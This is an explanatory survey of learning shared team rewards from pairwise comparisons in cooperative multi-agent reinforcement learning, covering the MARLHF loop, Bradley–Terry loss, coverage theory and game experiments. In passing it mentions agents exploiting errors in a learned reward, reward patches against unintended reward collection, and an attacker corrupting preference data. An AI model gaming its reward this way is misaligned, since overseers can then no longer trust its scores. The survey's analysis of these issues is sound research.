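# Learned reward models in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning: when training on comparisons matches training on a fixed reward

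## Team rewards, comparisons and the two-stage method

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number that rates the result (the reward), and changes so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several agents learn at once and all receive the same reward. Usually somebody writes the reward function in advance. Papers call this a fixed, oracle, true or well-defined reward.

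The reward function can instead be learned from comparisons. A judge looks at pairs of team behaviours and says which is better, and a neural network, called a learned reward model, is trained to predict those answers. The model's scores then replace the fixed reward when the team is trained. The resulting teams are sometimes about as good as teams trained on the fixed reward, and sometimes much worse.

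### Two agents writing one program

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning*, use a small coding task that illustrates the setting. Two agents, each a 3-billion-parameter language model, receive the description of a basic Python problem. One writes a helper function called `aux`, and the other writes `main`, which should call `aux`. A script joins the two functions into one file, which is the team's solution. Neither agent sees what the other is writing. If the first decides that `aux` should return a sorted list and the second assumes that it returns a count, the program breaks, although each function looks sensible on its own.

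The two texts together form the joint action. Each agent's observation is its prompt, which is partial because it leaves out the partner's work. The reward is based on the finished file, so the agents share it.

The standard formal model of this situation is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step, every agent sees its own part of the world, and all agents act at the same time. The world then moves to a new state, and the team gets one reward. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines the model with nine parts. $\mathbb{I}$ is the set of agents, $\mathbb{S}$ is the set of states, and $\mathbb{A}_i$ is the set of actions agent $i$ can take (for a language model, every text it can produce). $T$ gives the probability of each next state after a joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots,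 a_n)$, and $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ is the shared reward. $\mathbb{O}_i$ is the set of observations agent $i$ can receive, and $O$ gives their probabilities. $\mathcal{H}$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma$ is a discount that can make later rewards count for less.

Each agent remembers a local history $h_i$ of what it saw and did. Its policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ turns that history into probabilities over actions, and the team's policy is the product

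$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \prod_{i \in \mathbb{I}} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i).$$

The difficulty arises because the joint policy is a product of local policies. The agents choose independently given their histories, so the agent writing `main` cannot react to the helper that its partner is writing in the same turn. The goal of training is to find the set of local policies with the highest expected total reward.

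A centralised team drops this restriction. Its decisions depend on the joint history $\mathbf{h}$, which contains every agent's information, either because the agents pool what they know or because one coordinator decides for all of them. In the centralised version of the coding task, a single 7-billion-parameter model produces the joint response. Centralised teams can coordinate better, but Amato points out that the number of joint actions and observations grows exponentially with the number of agents. Decentralised teams avoid this growth at execution time, but finding the best policies for them is harder. In the worst case it is NEXP-complete (roughly, doubly exponential), whereas the problem for one fully informed decision-maker can be solved in polynomial time.

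Both labels describe what the agents know when they act. A trainer may still use every agent's information to improve a decentralised team, an arrangement Amato calls the most common in the field. Decentralised agents can also communicate. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) lets agents exchange messages and counts each message as part of the sender's action. Liu and colleagues' decentralised agents do not send such messages.

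### Why a team reward is hard to write

In a programming task, a reward that counts only passing unit tests gives full marks to a team whose second agent does everything inside `main` and ignores the helper. If the goal is to train collaboration, the reward must also depend on whether the agents collaborate.

The fixed reward that Liu and colleagues built for this task runs from 0 to 4. Valid code snippets earn 0.5, correct signatures for the two functions earn 0.4 and 0.6, and a file without syntax errors earns 1. The reward also rises with the share of unit tests passed, and there is a bonus of 1.5 if `main` calls `aux` and does more than wrap it. All of these numbers are judgement calls. The listed amounts already add up to 4 without the unit tests, so the description leaves the weight of the tests unclear, although users presumably care most about them.

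Their reward for a second task, in which two agents divide calls to software tools between them, also needed patches. It subtracts points for duplicated calls, inactive agents and excess calls, to stop the agents from collecting reward in ways the designers did not intend.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used one shared fixed reward in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier paper from largely the same group. They object that individual rewards require complex designs for every agent. They introduced MAGRPO, an algorithm for training on the shared reward, which the 2026 paper also uses.

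Comparisons avoid the need to set the weights by hand. Someone who cannot say whether calling the helper deserves 1.5 points or 0.7 might still be able to look at two programs and pick the one that shows better teamwork.

### From one agent to teams

The method comes from work on single agents. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) ran three processes in parallel. An agent controlled a simulated robot or played an Atari game and learned from predicted rewards. People compared pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long. A reward predictor trained on all the comparisons collected so far. They credited the basic idea to earlier work by Akrour and colleagues, among others, and applied it on a larger scale.

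Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons because they found that people gave more consistent comparisons than scores. On the robotics tasks, fitting a predictor to comparisons also worked much better than fitting it to numerical scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied widely. On Atari, neither method was consistently better.

With 700 labels, the learned reward nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight robotics tasks, although training was less stable. With 1,400 labels computed from the true reward, it did slightly better than the true reward. The suggested explanation is that the learned function also gives credit to behaviour that usually leads to reward later, which makes it easier to learn from. Results on Atari games were more mixed. Training on computed labels matched or nearly matched the true reward on *Pong* and *BeamRider*, but not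 on *Breakout* or *Space Invaders*. With 5,500 human labels, the agent could not get past the first level of *Qbert*, but it beat ordinary reinforcement learning on *Enduro*, a racing game, because the labellers favoured any progress towards passing other cars.

The evidence from human labels is limited. Each robotics curve with human labels shows a single run, while the curves with computed labels average five runs. One of the authors also did the human labelling for two of the tasks.

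*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) finds that most later methods for learning from preferences closely follow the two-stage method, and mainly add ways to use fewer labels or improve the policy training.

In *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) extended the two-stage method to several agents and called it multi-agent reinforcement learning from human feedback (MARLHF). They fit a reward model to a stored set of comparisons, then run a MARL algorithm on its predictions. Their theory also covers settings that are not cooperative. Each player has its own reward and gives its own label for each comparison, and the goal is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player gains by deviating alone. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) also begins by estimating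 a separate reward for each agent. In a fully cooperative team, all these rewards are the same, so one label per comparison is enough. Liu and colleagues apply this cooperative version to language models.

### The MARLHF loop

In their implementation, one round of training goes as follows.

1. The agents attempt a task, and a second model or team, the comparator, attempts the same task. In the very first round the agents supply both attempts.
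2. An annotator says which attempt is better. The method throws ties away.
3. Out of 20 labelled pairs, the method keeps the 4 whose winning attempts have the highest reward.
4. The reward model trains on the pairs in this store. In the default set-up older pairs stay available with less weight.
5. The reward model then stays fixed while the agents train. They make four attempts at each task, the model scores them, and the algorithm makes the attempts that beat their group's average more likely (a group-relative advantage, which does without a critic, the second network that many algorithms use to predict future reward). A penalty discourages the agents from drifting too far from a reference model.
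6. The improved agents produce new attempts, and the next round begins.

The fourth step rests on a model of choice that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write $R(\tau)$ for the total reward of a behaviour $\tau$ over all its turns. The probability that an annotator prefers $\tau$ to $\tau'$ is

$$\Pr(\tau \succ \tau') = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{e^{R(\tau)} + e^{R(\tau')}} = \sigma\big(R(\tau) - R(\tau')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}} .$$

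Only the difference between the two totals matters. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

The reward model $\widetilde{R}_\psi$ is a network with adjustable parameters $\psi$. It reads the joint history and the joint action at each turn and returns a number. Training lowers the loss

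$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RM}}(\psi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\Big[\widetilde{R}_\psi(\mathbf{h}^w_t, \mathbf{a}^w_t) - \widetilde{R}_\psi(\mathbf{h}^l_t, \mathbf{a}^l_t)\Big]\right)\right],$$

where $w$ marks the winner of a pair, $l$ the loser, $H$ the number of turns, and the average runs over the stored pairs.

Suppose the model predicts a total reward of 2.0 for the program the annotator preferred and 1.0 for the other. It then gives the annotator's choice a probability of $\sigma(2.0 - 1.0) = 0.731$, and the loss for this pair is $-\ln 0.731 = 0.313$. If the annotator had chosen the other program, the loss would have been 1.313. Training widens the gap between the preferred program and the other, and the gradient is largest for pairs the model ranks wrongly. When the gap reaches 3.0 in the right direction, the loss falls to 0.049 and the pair has little further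 effect on training.

The loss depends only on total predicted rewards, so it doesn't change with how a total is split across turns. For example, a winner with predicted rewards of 1.2 and 0.8 over two turns gives the same loss as one with 2.0 and 0. The label also applies to the whole team, so it doesn't show whether the helper or the main function made the difference. Working out which agent and which turn deserve credit is the credit assignment problem. Agents trained on fixed team rewards face this problem too, but a reward given at each turn at least specifies how much that turn was worth.

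A decentralised agent never observes the joint history that the reward model takes as input. The reward model is used only during training, and the trained agents act without it.

Christiano and colleagues updated the reward model and the agent concurrently, so the reward changed as the agent learned, and they chose learning algorithms that tolerate this. Freezing the reward model within each round keeps the reward fixed until the next round starts. Repeating the rounds matters because new behaviour needs new comparisons, an issue known in the theory as coverage. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, the predictor captured just part of the true reward. In *Pong*, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies.

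Liu and colleagues also test a shortcut that skips the reward model and updates the agents directly from the comparisons.

### Agents, comparator and annotator

The words in this literature invite confusion, partly because one language model could fill several of the positions.

The agents are the models in training. In the coding task, one agent writes `aux` and the other writes `main`. The comparator produces the other attempt in each pair. It might be an earlier version of the agents, their current version, a larger model from the same family, or an outside system such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The annotator, which could be a person, a language model or a rule, alone decides which attempt wins and produces no programs.

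A stronger comparator changes what the agents' attempts are compared against, and therefore which behaviours the reward model learns about, but it doesn't make the labels more accurate. A better annotator changes the labels without changing the attempts.

The name MARLHF adds to the confusion, since "human feedback" suggests people. Liu and colleagues' pseudocode lists a human annotator who follows the fixed reward, but in their experiments a program computes the fixed reward of both attempts and always labels the higher one the winner, whether it leads by 0.1 points or 3. The Bradley–Terry formula instead describes a judge who often gets close cases wrong.

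In Christiano and colleagues' method, both clips come from the agent itself, so there is no separate comparator. Zhang and colleagues take both behaviours from a dataset completed before training began.

### What counts as a match

A fair test trains two teams, one on the fixed reward and one on the learned reward model. Both teams use the same underlying models, the same information when they act, and the same learning algorithm. After training, both are scored on the same measure, either the fixed reward or a task measure such as the share of unit tests passed. The learned reward matches the fixed one if the two teams score about the same. The reward model's own predictions are unsuitable as the measure because a team can raise them by exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

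Liu and colleagues write that their preference methods come within 1% of the pass rate of MAGRPO, which is trained on the fixed reward, on a travel-planning task. But their 76.4% comes from a centralised system with an 8-billion-parameter model, while MAGRPO's 76.2% seems, from the paper's discussion, to come from a decentralised pair of 4-billion-parameter agents. The closer comparison is with the decentralised MARLHF team, which reached 70.5%. The test set has 22 trips, so a single trip is worth about 4.5 points, and neither this gap nor a claim of "about the same" means much without the spread across repeated runs.

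Holding the algorithm constant isolates the effect of the reward. Someone choosing a method for practical use may prefer a harder standard, which is to compare MARLHF with the best team that any algorithm can train on the fixed reward. They would also want to know how much compute each method needs, since this can differ even when the resulting teams perform equally well. On the tool-calling task, decentralised MARLHF took 10 hours on three GPUs, while MAGRPO took 4 hours on two GPUs of the same type.

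All these tests use tasks with a known reward, although the method is meant for tasks where nobody can write one down. Without a known reward, there would be no fixed-reward team to compare with and no common scale for the scores. Researchers therefore hide the reward from the learner and use it to produce the labels. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026), which trains single agents from preferences, describes this as standard practice for controlled evaluation. It also adds noise by drawing its labels at random with the Bradley–Terry probabilities.

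Studies differ in how well the reward is hidden. Christiano and colleagues removed episode endings triggered by the robot falling over, because these give away part of the task. Liu and colleagues, however, use their fixed reward both to label the pairs and to choose the 4 pairs out of 20 that the reward model is given. A user with only an annotator's verdicts could not make that selection. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using a learned reward model or a human-specified metric instead, but their main results use the fixed reward for selection. Those results probably somewhat overstate how well the method works, though it is hard to say by how much.

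Computed labels are also less noisy than human ones. On most of the Atari games, human labels did about as well as computed ones or slightly worse, and often only about as well as 40% fewer computed labels. On a four-legged robot task, however, human labels clearly did better, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that was standing upright.

A team trained on comparisons that equals the fixed-reward team on the 0-to-4 coding scale also inherits any flaws in that scale. Christiano and colleagues also tried goals for which they had no reward function, such as teaching a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, which took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. For those goals, they could only publish videos and let people judge.

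## Theory: what comparisons can reveal about a team's reward

Comparisons depend only on differences between total rewards, so many reward functions fit the same set of labels equally well. Some of these functions lead to the same team behaviour as the true reward, but others match it only on the compared behaviours and are badly wrong on the rest.

### What the labels leave open

The simplest ambiguity is a constant added to the reward at every step. If the constant is 5 points, two 20-step behaviours each gain 100 points and the difference between them stays the same, so comparing behaviours of equal length cannot reveal it. The constant is harmless if every episode has the same length. If the agents can influence the length, a positive constant encourages them to prolong the task, and a negative one encourages them to end it early. Comparing attempts of different lengths helps, because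 the constant then changes their totals by different amounts.

Whether comparisons reveal the scale of the reward depends on how the annotator chooses. An annotator who follows the Bradley–Terry formula picks a behaviour that leads by 1 point 73% of the time and one that leads by 2 points 88% of the time, so the size of the lead can be estimated from how often the lower-scoring behaviour is chosen. A rule that always picks the higher total reveals only the order, because its labels would stay the same if every reward were multiplied by 10. Even with Bradley–Terry labels, large leads are hard to measure. A behaviour that is 6 points ahead loses about 2.5 comparisons in 1,000, and one that is 8 points ahead loses about 0.3, so distinguishing the two leads takes thousands of comparisons.

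Comparisons also don't determine how the total reward is divided among steps. Zhang and colleagues give an example from *Overcooked*, a game in which two agents gather ingredients, cook dishes and serve them in a small grid kitchen. A reward for cooking and a reward for serving produce very similar totals because a complete scoring cycle includes both actions, but the two rewards have almost nothing in common at individual steps.

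The two rewards give the same totals only when the team serves every dish it cooks. If the totals agreed for every behaviour, both rewards would have the same best policy, although one might be harder to learn from. As it is, a team trained on the cooking reward could fill the kitchen with dishes that nobody serves. To rule out the cooking reward, the annotator needs to see an attempt in which somebody cooked a dish and nobody served it.

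Zhang and colleagues' measurements show that a reward model's accuracy on single steps can be a poor guide to how well the final team performs. They rescaled the true and predicted rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1, then computed the mean squared error between them. Two unrelated series would have an error of 2. In *Overcooked*, the reward model trained on their most varied dataset had an error of 2.04, and the team trained with that model scored 239. The model trained only on expert play had a lower error, 1.72, but its team scored 3.

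### One annotator per agent

Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026) make the most direct attempt at a guarantee in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*. They argue that people struggle to judge a whole team at once, particularly when its members have different jobs. Their method, MAGPIE, gives each agent its own annotator, who compares stretches of play by that agent's contribution. MAGPIE fits a separate reward model $\hat r^i(s, A)$ for each agent $i$, where $s$ is the state and $A$ the joint action, and trains the team on the sum of these local rewards.

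Their first theorem concerns an idealised procedure in which one agent at a time tries a different policy while the others keep theirs, and adopts the change if its annotator prefers the result. The procedure stops when no annotator prefers any further change. By assumption, an annotator prefers a change exactly when it raises the team's return (its discounted total reward). There are finitely many policies, so the procedure must stop, and it can stop only at a Nash equilibrium.

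This proof needs infinitely long stretches of play, because a short one could miss later consequences. Mu and colleagues also derive a finite length that suffices:

$$H \ge \log_\gamma \frac{\delta(1-\gamma)}{2 r_{\max}},$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per step and $\delta$ the smallest difference in return between any two stretches. With $r_{\max} = 1$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this comes to 757 steps. Their experiments use 3 to 20. They call the procedure conceptual and do not rely on this condition for the practical method.

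The practical method rests on another theorem. If the local reward models match the annotators perfectly, then any joint policy that maximises their sum is a Nash equilibrium for the true team reward. Learned models are never perfect, so a further theorem allows for an error of at most $\varepsilon_r$ in each local reward. Summing over $n$ agents gives an error of up to $n\varepsilon_r$ per step. Over an endless episode the errors add up to at most $n\varepsilon_r(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = n\varepsilon_r/(1-\gamma)$. The proof compares two policies, the current one and one in which a single agent has deviated, and each can be misjudged by this much. An agent can therefore gain at most

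$$\varepsilon = \frac{2n\varepsilon_r}{1-\gamma}$$

by deviating. For three agents, an error of 0.01 per local reward and a discount of 0.99, the result is $\varepsilon = 6$.

If each local reward lies between 0 and 1, the largest possible return is 300, and 6 is 2% of that. The returns of two competent teams could easily differ by less than 6. The figure is this large mainly because the horizon is long. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the same reward error would give 0.6.

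The same arithmetic supports a stronger conclusion than the one Mu and colleagues state, because it doesn't require that only one agent deviates. If training finds the best joint policy for the learned reward, that policy's return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best any joint policy could achieve. With one reward model for the whole team, as in the usual MARLHF set-up, the factor $n$ disappears and the bound becomes 2. So a learned reward can match a fixed one if the horizon is short, the algorithm comes close to the maximum and, hardest to achieve, the learned reward's error is small everywhere.

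#### How many comparisons would this take?

To reduce $\varepsilon$ from 6 to 0.6 at a discount of 0.99, the reward error has to fall tenfold. Mu and colleagues assume in this theorem that the error shrinks with $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons, so a tenfold reduction takes 100 times as many comparisons. However, their theorem about reward learning gives a weaker rate. It bounds the *squared* error by a quantity that includes a $1/\sqrt{N}$ term, so the guaranteed error shrinks no faster than $1/N^{1/4}$, and a tenfold reduction could take 10,000 times as many comparisons. That theorem also bounds an average over the collected data, while the equilibrium bound depends on the worst error over all states and joint actions. The proof does not derive a bound on the worst error from the bound on the average.

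Scale is also a problem. The reward-learning theorem identifies each local reward only up to a constant and a positive factor, and the factor can differ between agents, but the equilibrium bound uses one common factor. Suppose a change of policy raises agent 2's local return by 1 and lowers agent 1's by 0.8, so the true sum rises by 0.2. If agent 1's model has learned its reward at double scale, the predicted sum falls by 0.6, and training rejects the change even though it is an improvement.

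Finally, the bound applies to the sum of the local rewards, which may not equal the team's reward. Mu and colleagues assume that the team reward is some increasing function of the local rewards and choose the sum for convenience. If the true function were a product, local rewards of 1 and 1 would give a higher team reward than 3 and 0.1 (1 versus 0.3), but the sum would rank them the other way (2 versus 3.1).

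#### Can local approval conflict with the team's return?

MAGPIE's central assumption is that an agent's annotator prefers a change exactly when it raises the team's expected return. In the coding task with a helper and a main function, an annotator who judges only the author of `main` might well approve when that agent ignores an unreliable helper and does everything itself, even though the team reward removes the collaboration bonus for this.

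Mu and colleagues expect such conflicts to be rare in cooperative tasks, and they add a penalty to the reward model's loss when a locally preferred behaviour has a lower predicted sum. Their simulated annotators are rules that already include effects on teammates. In a simulated phone factory, for example, the rule for the first station subtracts points when the second station's buffer overflows. This is sensible, but writing such a rule requires knowing how one station affects the next. An annotator who satisfied the assumption exactly would have to rank every change by its effect on the whole team, which is the judgement the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

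Another difficulty is that the assumption ties the verdict on two sampled stretches of play to the *expected* returns of the policies that produced them. Orders arrive at the simulated factory at random, so a better policy will sometimes produce the worse-looking sample. A real annotator would then prefer the worse policy despite judging the samples correctly.

The other demanding assumption is coverage. The reward-learning theorem needs comparisons that cover every relevant combination of state and joint action. Three agents with five actions each have 125 joint actions in every state, and six such agents have 15,625. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is idealised and respond by collecting new comparisons throughout training, which improves the data on combinations the current team reaches but helps less with those it never reaches.

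### When data on a good policy are not enough

Zhang and colleagues ask how much coverage a dataset needs if it is complete before training starts. Earlier work had shown that for a single agent, data on the best policy are enough if the learner is pessimistic, meaning it gives low values to behaviour the data barely cover. Zhang and colleagues use two small games to show that such data are not enough with several players. In each game, one player picks a row and wants a high payoff, while the other picks a column and wants a low one.

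| | Game 1, $a_1$ | Game 1, $a_2$ | Game 2, $a_1$ | Game 2, $a_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b_1$ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $b_2$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The equilibrium of Game 1 is $(a_1, b_1)$, and that of Game 2 is $(a_2, b_2)$. Suppose the dataset contains only these two combinations. Both have a reward of 0.5 in both games, so either is equally likely to be preferred in any comparison between them, and the learner cannot tell which game it is in. The usual measure of failure is the Nash gap, the sum of what each player could gain by changing strategy alone. Any policy's gaps in the two games add up to 1, so its gap is at least 0.5 in at least one of them.

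The missing information is what happens when one player deviates from an equilibrium. Data with *unilateral coverage* include this information because they cover an equilibrium and every policy that results when a single player departs from it while the others keep their policies. This requires covering far fewer joint actions than full coverage does. For a fixed equilibrium action in a given state, six agents with five actions each have 24 single deviations, out of 15,625 joint actions.

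Zhang and colleagues prove that unilateral coverage is sufficient. For every joint policy, their algorithm makes a pessimistic estimate of how much each player gets under that policy and an optimistic estimate of how much the player could get by deviating. It then selects the policy with the smallest difference between the two estimates. The algorithm is too slow for practical use, and their experiments use a different method.

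To state the theorem, they measure how uncertain a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ leaves the value of a policy $\pi$:

$$U_{\mathcal{D}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi \sum_{h=1}^{H} \Big( \|\bar\psi_h(s_h, \mathbf{a}_h)\|_{[\Sigma^r_{\mathcal{D}}]^{-1}} + \|\psi(s_h, \mathbf{a}_h)\|_{[\Sigma^{\mathbb{P}}_{\mathcal{D},h}]^{-1}} \Big).$$

Here $\psi$ represents a state and joint action as a vector, and $\bar\psi_h$ is the same vector with the step $h$ marked. The matrix $\Sigma^r_{\mathcal{D}}$ collects the differences between the compared behaviours, and $\Sigma^{\mathbb{P}}_{\mathcal{D},h}$ collects the states and joint actions that occur at step $h$. The first term of $U_{\mathcal{D}}$ concerns rewards and the second concerns the environment's transitions. Each term is large where the data contain little variation. Single-policy coverage means $U_{\mathcal{D}}$ is small at an equilibrium $\pi^*$. Unilateral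 coverage means it also stays small when any one player changes its policy, and uniform coverage means it is small for every joint policy.

The reward term is too strict because it measures uncertainty about the absolute reward of each step, which comparisons cannot fully remove, as the free constant shows. In the two games above, with the settings of the main theorem, the reward uncertainty of either equilibrium stays above 0.7 however many comparisons the learner sees. Strictly speaking, the counterexample's dataset therefore fails the definition of single-policy coverage, although the two games remain indistinguishable. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* handles this better by basing its unilateral coverage condition for rewards on differences between a policy's behaviour and behaviour in the data.

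The counterexample is also a contest. A cooperative team is in a better position because its joint action can be treated as a single agent's action, so the reasoning for single agents applies. If the data cover the best joint policy, a pessimistic learner that can search all joint policies will choose one nearly as good, since it rates the best policy close to its true value and does not overrate the others. However, nobody knows the best joint policy in advance, so nobody can check whether the data cover it.

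#### Newer results on coverage

Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, similarly object that unilateral coverage refers to an equilibrium the learner is still trying to find. They replace it with coverage around a known reference policy and its single-player deviations, which a researcher can check or arrange. Their method penalizes the learner for moving away from the reference, much as the MARLHF loop penalizes its agents, and needs no other form of pessimism.

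With $n$ data points, the equilibrium error shrinks as $1/n$, compared with $1/\sqrt{n}$ in earlier work. The bound contains a factor of $e^{\eta m}$, where $m$ is the number of players and $\eta$ is larger when the penalty is weaker. With $\eta = 1$, the factor is about 20 for three players and about 22,000 for ten. The guarantee is for an equilibrium of the game with the penalty included, and that equilibrium may lie close to a mediocre reference policy. The theorem covers one-step games in which the learner observes noisy rewards, so it does not yet apply to comparisons.

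Wrong labels do more harm when coverage is weaker. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* considers an attacker who can alter a share $\epsilon$ of the dataset. The bound on the resulting Nash gap grows almost in proportion to $\epsilon$ under uniform coverage, but with $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ under unilateral coverage. Ignoring constants, altering 1% of the data therefore adds about 0.1 to the bound under unilateral coverage, compared with 0.01 under uniform coverage. Whether the worse rate is unavoidable remains open. The full bound for uniform coverage also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps, so it is useful only for short tasks.

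### A team that settles for 6 out of 10

All of these guarantees concern equilibria. In a cooperative team, the best joint policy is always an equilibrium, because no change can improve on it, but a team can also have worse equilibria. A made-up example shows how a team can satisfy an equilibrium guarantee and still do poorly.

Two agents each choose A or B once, at the same time. The true team reward is 10 if both choose A, 6 if both choose B, and 0 if they choose differently. The dataset contains BB, AB and BA, but not AA. The reward model gives each agent's action a score and adds the two scores.

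| Joint action | True reward | In the data? | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 10 | no | −6 |
| AB | 0 | yes | 0 |
| BA | 0 | yes | 0 |
| BB | 6 | yes | 6 |

This model fits the data exactly. Replacing one B with an A lowers the reward by 6 points, so the model predicts that replacing both lowers it by 12, which puts AA at −6. Adding a constant to all rewards still leaves AA 12 points below BB. A team trained on this reward chooses BB. Either agent would lose 6 points by switching alone, so BB is an equilibrium with a Nash gap of zero. The data contain BB and both of its single deviations, which is perfect unilateral coverage, yet the team gets only 6 of the 10 points available.

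More comparisons among BB, AB and BA would change nothing. A more flexible model with a separate number for each joint action would make no false prediction about AA, but it could assign AA any value, and a pessimistic learner would still choose BB. Collecting new attempts during training helps only if AA occurs in them. If each agent independently tries A 5% of the time, AA occurs in about one attempt in 400.

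Once the comparisons include AA, even the additive model can learn to rank it first. The best additive fit does so if annotators compare all pairs equally often and their labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. The model still cannot represent the true rewards, because it forces AA and BB to add up to the same total as AB and BA, whereas the true totals are 16 and 0. The fit also wrongly ranks AB above BB, but this does no harm here.

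Zhang and colleagues' practical reward model has this additive form. It scores each agent's own action in the current state and sums the scores. The restriction is milder in a game with many steps, because the next state usually shows how the actions combined and the model can reward that. MAGPIE's local rewards take the whole joint action as input, so their sum could represent the example. But to prove that training converges to the best joint policy, Mu and colleagues assume that the team's optimal value is a sum of one term per agent, and the example violates that assumption.

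Choosing a model by its fit to recorded data would not expose the problem, since the additive model fits perfectly. To choose how much interaction between agents to model, *Rank Without an Oracle* (2026) also considers the joint policies that would be deployed under each candidate model, and variants of those policies with one agent replaced. That should help when the candidates lead to different policies, but in the example both kinds of model can lead to BB.

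### Testing coverage in games

Zhang and colleagues tested their ideas on *Overcooked* and three simpler games. In *Spread*, agents must each occupy a different landmark. In *Reference*, each of two agents knows only its partner's target and has to communicate it. In *Tag*, three agents chase prey that follows a fixed policy. The researchers first trained expert agents on the true reward, saving weaker versions during training. They then mixed expert, weaker and random play to make four datasets of equal size for each game. Each dataset had 38,400 recorded episodes in the simpler games and 960 in *Overcooked*, with ten times as many pairs as episodes. They labeled the pairs using Bradley–Terry probabilities computed from the true returns.

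The table gives the mix of play in each dataset and the average score of the trained team. Higher is better, including for the negative scores.

| Dataset | Expert : one weaker agent : all weaker : random | *Spread* | *Reference* | *Overcooked* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversified | 1 : 1 : 1 : 1 | −21.2 | −18.9 | 238.9 ± 3.5 |
| Mix-Unilateral | 2 : 1 : 0 : 1 | −21.0 | −18.8 | 221.8 ± 26.7 |
| Mix-Expert | 3 : 0 : 0 : 1 | −21.0 | −18.8 | 35.3 ± 55.2 |
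| Pure-Expert | 4 : 0 : 0 : 0 | −21.0 | −29.0 | 3.4 ± 7.2 |

The comparison between Mix-Unilateral and Mix-Expert comes closest to testing the theorem, because only Mix-Unilateral contains teams with one weaker member. The difference is very large in *Overcooked* and absent in *Spread* and *Reference*. In *Reference*, adding some random play to the expert data was enough. This is plausible for a game of 26 steps, where random agents reach many of the relevant situations by chance, whereas they rarely complete a dish in *Overcooked*. In *Tag*, which requires precise movements, Zhang and colleagues found that the share of expert play mattered more than variety.

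*Reference* gives a convincing reason why expert data alone can fail. Expert teams often follow a fixed pattern from the first step, and a reward model can learn to recognise that pattern instead of what earns the reward. The paper's model trained on expert data gave nearly uninformative predictions.

#### Smoothing and staying close to the data

Zhang and colleagues add two remedies to the basic method. The first addresses the tendency of reward models trained only on comparisons to concentrate reward on a few steps. It adds a penalty to the loss for squared differences between the predicted rewards of neighbouring steps. This favours the smoothest of the reward functions that fit the labels about equally well, but it adds no evidence about which of them is true.

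With the varied dataset, smoothing improved the score from −22.2 to −20.8 in *Spread* and from −21.9 to −18.9 in *Reference*. The teams did slightly better without smoothing in *Tag* (30.8 against 28.9) and *Overcooked* (240 against 239). The true reward is sparse in both, and in *Tag* it comes only at the moment of a catch, so a smooth reward is a poor assumption.

The second remedy keeps the team's behaviour close to the data. A separate network learns to imitate the recorded behaviour, and the agents receive the learned reward plus $\beta \log \pi_b(s, \mathbf{a})$, where $\pi_b$ is the policy this network learns. The added term penalises actions that are rare in the data. How much this helped depended on the game. In *Overcooked*, teams scored 0 with $\beta = 0$ or 0.1, 150 with $\beta = 1$, and 239 with $\beta = 10$. In *Tag*, the score rose from 4 without the penalty to 29 with $\beta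 = 10$. In *Spread*, $\beta = 1$ improved the score from −22.6 to −20.8, about as much as smoothing did. In *Reference*, $\beta = 1$ improved it from −19.7 to −18.9, less than smoothing did.

These results make it hard to tell how much the learned reward contributed. Zhang and colleagues don't report results for a team trained on the penalty alone, or for one trained on the true reward with the same recorded data. A team trained on the true reward might also fail on expert data, because those data don't include what happens after a bad action. In *Reference*, the reward model was probably at fault, since its error rose from about 1.1 to 2.3 when only expert data were available. In *Overcooked*, the error was lowest for the expert data, so the collapse of the team trained on them could have another cause.

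The method also performed poorly with larger teams. In *Spread* with four agents, the Mix-Unilateral team scored −31.1 per agent, compared with −50.8 for randomly acting agents. With seven agents, the trained team scored −25.5, worse than the random team's −23.6.

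## Experiments in games and simulated control

Zhang and colleagues trained their agents on a fixed set of recorded play. In most of the experiments below, the agents keep producing new attempts while they learn, so the comparisons reflect the team's behaviour as it changes. Some studies also ask the annotator about individual agents, because judging only the whole team reveals little about what each agent did well.

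### Team labels and agent labels

*Decoding Global Preferences* (Zhu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt to design a reward model for teams. The model, MAPT, is built from transformers, the kind of network used in language models, and captures how the value of an action depends on earlier events and on what teammates are doing. It predicts the total reward as a weighted sum over agents and steps, so a decisive moment can count for more than a routine one.

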